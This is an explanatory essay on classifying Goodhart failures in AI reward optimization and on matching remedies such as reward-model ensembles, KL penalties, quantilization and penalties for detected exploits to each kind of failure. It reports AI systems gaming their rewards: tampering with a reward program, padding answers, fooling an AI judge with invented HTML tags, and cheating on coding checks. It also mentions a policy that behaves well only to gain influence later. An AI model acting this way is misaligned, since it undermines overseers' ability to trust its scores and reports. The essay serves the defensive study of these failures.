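Demski and Garrabrant weren't sure how to classify an AI system that takes control of its reward button. The classification depends on what counts as the proxy. Suppose an agent earns a point for each diamond it delivers and rewrites its reward program to award points for rocks. If the proxy is whatever number the program outputs, this is metric manipulation, a causal failure. If the proxy is the original rule, the agent correctly scores zero because it delivered no diamonds. In that case the agent has stopped optimizing the proxy, which none of the four variants describes.

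*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* asks whether such tampering belongs in the same category as the conduct of executives at Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, who inflated its reported earnings to collect bonuses. The two belong together if the proxy is the reported number.

An adversary can also act before the designer has chosen a proxy. Manheim describes opponents who feed a victim false training data, for instance by posting fake reviews, or who set up sources that look especially informative to a system that chooses its own data. The usual definition of the adversarial variant doesn't quite cover these cases because it assumes that the proxy is already in use. Optimization may still lead to an extremal failure if the resulting proxy works on ordinary cases and fails only on ones the opponent has prepared. If the proxy fails on ordinary cases too, it was a bad measure before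 anyone optimized it.

Manheim's list leaves out a related problem, in which predictions influence the data used to check them. For example, a system predicts more crime in areas with large minority populations, so more police go there and record more crime. Those records seem to confirm the prediction and become training data for the next version. The mechanism is causal, because patrols raise recorded crime even if actual crime stays the same. But comparing the predictions with the records would not reveal the failure.

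Misleading local incentives are harder to fit into the four categories. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* gives the example of a tax that takes 10% of incomes up to some limit and 15% of the whole income above it. With a limit of $50,000, a person who earns exactly that keeps $45,000, and she would have to earn over $52,900 to keep more. In another example, an agent learning to cross a room received frequent penalties and few rewards, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. It learned to leave at once. Crossing the room well might have scored higher, but the agent did not learn how.

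The agent's failure could disappear if it searched harder for a high score, whereas harder optimization typically makes the four variants worse. This is a good reason to treat it as a different problem, and perhaps not to call it Goodhart's law. But in the tax example, someone who can't earn more than $52,000 does best for herself by stopping at $50,000, so better optimization would not change her choice.

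*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes three kinds of gaming that Bevan and Hood identified in Soviet production targets. One is output distortion, in which people meet a target by neglecting something important that nobody measures. For example, English hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to emergency departments, which had waiting-time targets. Output distortion is similar to the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Another is threshold effects, in which performance crowds around the target, and this resembles the tax example.

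In the ratchet effect, a factory director who could exceed the plan by 25% exceeds it by only 5%, because a better result would raise next year's target. He is exploiting the measure for his own ends, so he fits the general definition of the adversarial variant. But he keeps the proxy low, while the models in the 2018 paper all concern agents who benefit when the regulator selects a high value. Those models also cover only a single round, so they don't account for the effect of this year's result on next year's target.

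Labels that miss what people intend can also cause failure. If G is the intended goal, mislabelling is part of the error ξ and can lead to any of the variants. But ξ doesn't include the mistake if G is defined as whatever the labellers approve of.

Most of these candidates describe how a proxy came to be flawed or why a flaw is hard to detect. The three better candidates for a new category are replacing the proxy, getting stuck at a local optimum, and holding a measure down over several rounds. All three fall outside the paper's stated aim, quoted in MIRI's announcement, of categorizing "a class of simple statistical misalignments".

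### A division that covers every case

It is possible to divide the failures in a way that leaves no gaps. Let g(m) be the average goal among outcomes with proxy value m before optimization. Optimization either leaves this average the same at every proxy value, as reweighting by score does, or changes it at some. In general, the change in the average goal is the sum of two parts:

- the change that would result if the proxy values shifted but g stayed the same;
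- the change in g itself, averaged over the new proxy values.

In the help-desk example, the first part was a gain of 2.4 points in average quality and the second a loss of 1.8.

The regressional variant belongs entirely to the first part, and the causal variant to the second. The other two can belong to either.

| Variant | The original relationship decides | The relationship changes |
|---|---|---|
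| Regressional | The highest noisy score is partly luck | – |
| Extremal | Gans's worst output wins best-of-n because it scores highest | A trained policy produces unfamiliar responses that are worse than earlier ones with the same score |
| Causal | – | Padding makes long responses no better than short ones used to be |
| Adversarial | Pretenders pass more tests than honest systems | Breeders produce cobras that were never in the wild |

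Manheim similarly distinguishes failures in which the objective no longer matches the goal from failures in which the learned relationship has changed. He puts the regressional and extremal variants in the first group and the causal variant in the second. This works for extremal failures under pure selection, but a trained policy can also change how a given score relates to the goal.

The division doesn't cover proxy values that never occurred before optimization, because g has no earlier value there to compare with. A change in g also isn't always harmful. In the length model, making every response more informative by 3.55 raised the average quality at each length by 1.77. Nor does the division tell a designer what went wrong, since g changes in the same way whether a policy pads its answers habitually or to get a higher score from its grader.

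### Rival classifications

AI safety researchers have also sorted failures by the stage of development that introduces them. A designer starts with an ideal, picks a formal language that can express it only approximately, writes an objective in that language, and implements it in code, which produces behaviour. In this scheme, the regressional variant arises because even the best objective the language can express differs from the ideal. The extremal variant arises because the objective the designer wrote is worse than that best one, for example because it ignores side effects. The causal variant corresponds to tampering with the implementation, and an adversary can exploit a mismatch at almost any stage.

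This helps a developer locate the fault, which the four variants do not. But the correspondence is only approximate. A poorly chosen formal language can produce systematic errors as well as noise, so it may also cause extremal failures. The causal variant also doesn't require tampering, since a policy that pads its answers can exploit the objective as written.

Mateusz's post presents a typology developed at the research organisation Convergence Analysis and credits the ideas to Justin. The typology sorts failures by whether the person was wrong about which variables in the causal diagram affect which (structure), how strongly or in what form they do so (function), or how the random components are distributed (randomness). Each belief may have been wrong from the start, gone out of date, or become wrong because of the person's own action. Mateusz assigns the causal variant to structure and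 the extremal variant to function, and treats the adversarial variant as a case where the world has changed since the person learned about it.

The randomness category explicitly covers heavy-tailed errors, which fit awkwardly between the regressional and extremal variants in the taxonomy. One of Mateusz's examples is a planner who assumes that accident severity has a thin tail and so prepares too little for the worst accidents. He also notes that noise simply added to the target doesn't affect which action is best, but noise that interacts with the action can. The weakness of his typology is its breadth. His examples of functional errors include the belief that planets move in circles, which was mistaken but didn't involve a measure that anyone was optimizing.

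In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner challenges an assumption behind all of these schemes, that there is a definite goal G that the proxy can diverge from. He argues that humans are physical systems without a fixed set of preferences. To infer what a person wants, one has to choose a model of that person, and different models give different answers. He thinks the choice should depend on how people themselves want to be modelled.

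This matters most for outputs that people can't judge competently. A system that optimizes a model of human approval may produce something that people would immediately reject, or something that deceives them into approving. In both cases it has clearly gone wrong. But it may also produce a plan that similar people disagree about, or one that the same person would judge differently depending on the order in which she read some books. Then the error M − G, the gap between the proxy and the goal, has no definite value.

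Steiner considers replacing true values with preferences for which the evidence is overwhelming, but finds it hard to explain everything we would call bad behaviour in a learning system this way. The problem is less severe for many practical purposes. For example, any plausible model of a customer's preferences would include wanting to know whether the assistant really checked her account.

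## Matching remedies to variants

A remedy that works against one variant may do nothing about another. Averaging several reward models reduces random error, for example, but it won't stop a policy from padding its answers if all the models give longer answers higher scores. Wang and colleagues sort remedies by whether they act on how much of the goal the proxy captures, how hard the policy optimizes, or how the policy and its grader adapt to each other. Sorting by variant is more useful to a developer who already knows what is going wrong.

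### Labels and shrinkage

The main remedy for the regressional variant is a proxy with smaller errors. More preference labels help if the errors come from limited data. When the goal and the error each have a variance of 1, the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an average goal value of 1.77. If more labels halved the error variance, the average would rise to 2.05.

Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one reached that loss with a larger network and the other with more data. They found only weak evidence for this, but if it is true, a developer can choose whichever is cheaper.

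Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct mistakes the annotators share, and it helps little with responses the base policy would almost never write.

Shrinking the scores by λ corrects the forecast for the winner from 3.55 to 1.77, but it doesn't change the choice if all the scores are equally noisy.

### Averaging five reward models

Suppose each of the J reward models in an ensemble has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

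σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For five models with σ² = 1, the variance of the averaged error is 0.20 if the errors are independent and 0.68 if their correlation is 0.6. The table shows the results when a developer keeps the best of 100 responses and the goal again has a variance of 1.

| Scorer | Error variance | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.00 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
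| Average of five, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 3.25 | 1.93 |
| Average of five, independent errors | 0.20 | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| The goal itself | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Correlated errors limit the ensemble to less than a third of the improvement that independent errors would allow. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the goal to only 1.98.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) converts the correlation between models' errors into an effective number of independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The paper also estimates an effective number of about 1.5 for real ensembles of four. That estimate may be too low, because the errors were measured against another reward model's scores. Any noise in those scores affects all four models' estimated errors equally,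 so it looks like an error the models share.

Disagreement between the models is a poor guide to how reliable their average is. In the example, the five scores for a response have an average variance of 0.80 if the errors are independent and 0.32 if they are correlated. The ensemble with correlated errors disagrees less but has the larger error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all five models give an extra point to any response with a table in it, their scores look exactly as they would if tables made responses better.

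### Taking the average or the worst case

Suppose four of five reward models give a response a score of 1, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 11. The average is 3, so the response beats a rival that all five models score at 2. Two more pessimistic rules avoid this error. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores, which is 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores from their average, and with a multiplier of 0.5 the response gets 3 − 8 = −5. The rival still scores 2 under both rules, so it ranks higher.

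When errors are ordinary noise, pessimism (ranking each response by its lowest score) does worse than averaging the scores. In the best-of-100 example with five independent errors, it gives an average goal value of about 2.1, compared with 2.29 for averaging. Pessimism is mainly useful on unfamiliar responses, where one model may make a very large mistake that the others don't.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules using ensembles of five reward models. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model served as the gold standard. With best-of-n and clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, the improvement rose to as much as about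 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not, even with 12,500 draws.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The five models in each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalize better if their members also come from separate pretraining runs. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, but policies still exploited flaws that every member shared, even in the more varied ensembles.

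Researchers later looked for ensembles that use fewer computing resources. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some put several output layers on one shared network, while others used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. In one comparison, the adapters resisted reward hacking better. Another approach averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, so only one network has to run.

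More elaborate ways of combining scores have not clearly outperformed a plain average. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the lowest score, penalizing uncertainty and weighting the models based on their correlations each did so for 13. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 problems, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have got right. However, the model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

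### Early stopping and KL penalties

Several remedies for the extremal variant limit how far optimization can go. Early stopping ends training before performance on the goal starts to fall, but the proxy score alone doesn't show when that will happen. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. With Llama 2 7B as the policy, this method gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

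Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. Their training algorithm, PPO, also has a built-in penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the policy. For reasons they couldn't explain, this penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty for moving away from the base policy.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method called reference resets, which periodically makes the current policy the new reference point for the KL penalty. In theory this should be no better than a weaker ordinary penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by e^(r/β), so k rounds multiply it by e^(kr/β), and a single round with a penalty of β/k would ideally do the same.

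Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched this. A larger policy from another family gained nothing from resets. Since the ideal policies are identical, any advantage must come from the path training takes.

The researchers think the advantage comes from avoiding sharp peaks in the reward. Two nearly identical responses should be about equally good, so if their scores differ greatly, at least one score is probably wrong. Their own remedy, gradient regularization, penalizes sharpness directly. Training maximizes the reward minus a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's weights change. This steers the policy towards flatter regions.

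Researchers compared the remedies on several tasks. The table gives results for policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The win rate is against reference answers to general instructions, and the accuracies are on school mathematics problems.

| Training | Reward model (win rate) | AI judge (accuracy) | Rule-based check (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
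| No safeguard | 21.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 29.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The AI judge was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answer. Without a safeguard, the policy learned to raise its scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and accuracy collapsed. The KL penalty prevented this. When a rule checked the answers instead, there was little for the penalty to prevent, and it lowered the accuracy of a policy with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2%.

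*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar drawback. Raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in a setting where training without the penalty made cheating rarer. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the base policy's mix of honest and dishonest successes. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

Gradient regularization depends on exploits being sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could backfire if a reward model has broad regions of undeserved high scores, but they know of no such model. Tiwari and colleagues may have found one, because when they altered the token strings that fooled the small Skywork model, the scores stayed high over a wide area around each string. They varied the text rather than the policy's weights, so this doesn't refute the method, but it is a reason to check the goal independently.

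### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's responses by proxy score, makes each response at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm measured as a number that is never negative, it follows that

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (average harm under the base policy) / q.

When q is 1%, at most one in 100 of the selected responses will be dangerous if one in 10,000 of the base policy's responses is. This holds however bad the proxy is and however heavy the tail of its error.

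Best-of-n satisfies the same limit with 1/q = n, but the quantilizer has the highest average proxy score of all policies that satisfy it. In the model with one noisy scorer, choosing from the top 1% gives an average goal value of 1.88, compared with 1.77 for best-of-100.

The choice of q matters a great deal. In Gans's three-output example, the worst output, C, has the highest score and makes up 2% of the base policy's responses. The table shows what a quantilizer would produce.

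| Fraction q | Share of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (base policy) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 51% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer's best score is higher than best-of-n's peak of 0.84. At q = 2%, however, it does as badly as its guarantee allows, because capping C at 50 times its original probability still lets C appear every time. The guarantee is therefore useful against rare disasters but not against faults that are already fairly common in the base policy.

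### Fresh labels in several rounds

Iterated training instead extends the range in which the proxy works, because each round trains a new reward model on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, one round that covers the whole distance gives a gold score of

d(α − β log d).

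Now divide the distance into k equal rounds. Each covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Since log(d/k) is log d − log k, the k rounds together give

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is therefore β·d·log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives 3.1, two give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d/k add up. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the gain would be unlimited. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become short enough, but don't know how short.

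"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that retraining the reward model over several rounds will not reduce the regressional variant, because the α term is the same with one round or many. This assumes that each new reward model is no more accurate than the last. But a developer who pools the labels from all rounds has more data, which should reduce noise.

As in the help-desk example, fresh labels can also correct causal failures, provided that the annotators aren't fooled too.

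### Removing the reward for length

A remedy for a spurious feature has to keep the policy from benefiting when it adds that feature, preferably without discarding information. In the earlier model of length, X is a response's informativeness, L is its length, and S is a direct but noisy estimate of X. The best guess of X, used as the score, is (S + L)/3, so three units of padding raise the score by 1.

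One remedy is counterfactual training data. The developer takes a response, adds padding that leaves its content unchanged, and labels the two versions as equally good. With enough such pairs, the reward model learns not to reward padding. In this simple model, it then has to ignore length, and its best remaining score is S/2.

Another remedy is to give the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training uses the sum of their scores to predict people's choices, and also pushes one head to track length and the other to have no correlation with length. The developer then discards the length head. In this model, the remaining head gives (S − L/2)/3.

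| Score | Effect of three units of padding | Average informativeness of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (S + L)/3, the original | +1.0 | 2.05 |
| S/2, after counterfactual training | 0 | 1.77 |
| (S − L/2)/3, uncorrelated with length | −0.5 | 1.02 |

Making the score uncorrelated with length overcorrects. Informative responses really are longer, so the score has to penalize length enough to cancel this. Counterfactual pairs instead target the effect of adding length, which is what a policy can exploit. Even they discard useful evidence when the developer only selects among natural responses, because length helps identify the informative ones.

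Fein and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection in several of the recent reward models they tested.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a more general version, which splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits. The developer can then train only on the clean part, subtract the other part as a penalty, or strengthen the penalty automatically whenever exploitation exceeds a set limit. All three depend on a correct split. If the split puts a useful feature in the exploit part, the policy will learn to avoid that feature.

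### Making exploits harder to find or less rewarding

In adversarial training, the developer searches for poor responses that score highly and adds them to the reward model's training data as examples of what not to reward. This corrects only the flaws that the search finds. For example, training the Qwen process reward model on misleading token strings would probably not have stopped it from giving perfect scores to a sentence with no content.

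Other remedies change what the policy learns from its exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several of them on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example solutions to cheat. Subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a check detected cheating reduced cheating and preserved performance on the real task. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on tests outside the training tasks, from 38% to 15% on one coding benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

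Changing the prompts was less successful. A strict prompt reduced the true reward to zero, and a lenient one left it near 40%. Removing the dishonest examples before training worked best where it was possible. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

How well a penalty works depends on which exploits its detector catches. Suppose an exploit is worth 1 point and the detector catches half of all attempts. Any penalty above 2 points then makes the exploit lose points on average. But if the detector always catches one kind of exploit and never catches another, no penalty will discourage the second kind, and training may shift the policy towards it.

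A developer uses a held-out grader only to check the policy, never to train it. The policy can't adapt to that grader's particular mistakes unless it learns or infers how the grader works. The held-out grader's errors also need to be independent of the training grader's. In the best-of-100 example with one reward model, an independent held-out grader would give the winner an average score of 1.77, which matches its true average. If the two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the held-out grader would give 2.84.

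Choosing a held-out grader is hard when no answer key exists. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families for this role. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two would often have given opposite results.

None of these remedies would reliably expose a policy that behaves well in order to gain influence later, because its responses deserve their high scores for as long as it predicts that good behaviour will serve its goal. Removing that incentive might help, but doing so requires knowing the goal.

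### What a mismatch costs

The KL penalty is a poor defence against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier power-law example, a policy that occasionally produced responses scoring over a million raised its average score by 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. To cancel this gain, β would have to be about 66,000 points per nat, which would also rule out almost any real improvement. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the policy could gain the same 10 points with about a ninth of the divergence by using responses that score over ten million.

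Limiting each response's score solves this problem. With a maximum score of 10, the same policy would gain at most 0.0001 points. If the penalty is then very weak, the ideal policy chooses at random among the responses that reach the maximum, making it a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the average score instead would not work, since the policy could reach the limit while staying almost identical to the base policy. This mismatch has been proven possible but has not been observed.

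An ensemble whose members share a flaw is a more realistic example of a mismatched remedy. The designer who fitted a straight line to the quality of responses up to 400 words long could fit five such lines instead, each to its own sample of 1,000 noisy ratings. All five would predict a quality of about 16 for a response of 2,000 words, although the true value is 0. The predictions would typically differ by less than 1, so taking the lowest would reduce the estimate by only about 0.6. An uncertainty penalty with a multiplier of 0.5 would reduce it by about 0.1.

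She would have paid for five models and gained false confidence from their agreement. A few expert ratings of 2,000-word responses would have revealed the mistake, and a limit on how far the policy could move from its usual response lengths would have limited its effect.

### Which remedy for which variant

| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Leaves untouched | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Regressional | Annotators' shared mistakes, unfamiliar responses | Halving the error variance raises the best-of-100 goal from 1.77 to 2.05 |
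| Shrinkage | Regressional, in the forecast only | The choice, if scores are equally noisy | Corrects the forecast from 3.55 to 1.77 |
| Averaging reward models | Regressional | Errors that the models share | Gold score up to 30% higher with clean labels |
| Pessimistic ensembles | Extremal, where the models disagree | Errors that the models share | No overoptimization with 12,500 draws |
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Extremal | Flaws near the base policy; heavy tails | With a KL penalty, 55.5% accuracy instead of 1.9% under a faulty judge, but 44.2% instead of 52.1% for a small policy under a sound check |
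| Gradient regularization | Extremal, at sharp peaks | Broad regions of undeserved high scores | 67.8% accuracy instead of 1.9% under the same faulty judge |
| Quantilization | Extremal, including heavy tails | Faults already common in the base policy | Average harm at most 1/q times the base policy's |
| Limit on each score | Heavy-tailed errors | Flaws below the limit | Prevents unlimited proxy gains |
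| Fresh labels in k rounds | Extremal, and causal if annotators notice | Annotators' shared mistakes | Predicted gain of β·d·log k |
| Counterfactual pairs | Causal | Features that nobody thought to test | Padding no longer pays, but the best-of-100 result falls from 2.05 to 1.77 |
| Adversarial training | Causal and adversarial | Exploits that the search misses | Depends on the search |
| Penalties for detected exploits | Causal and adversarial | Exploits that the detector misses | Cheating down from 38% to 15% on one benchmark |
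| Held-out grader | Reveals any variant but doesn't correct it | Errors shared with the training grader | Scores the winner at 1.77 if independent, 2.84 if errors correlate at 0.6 |
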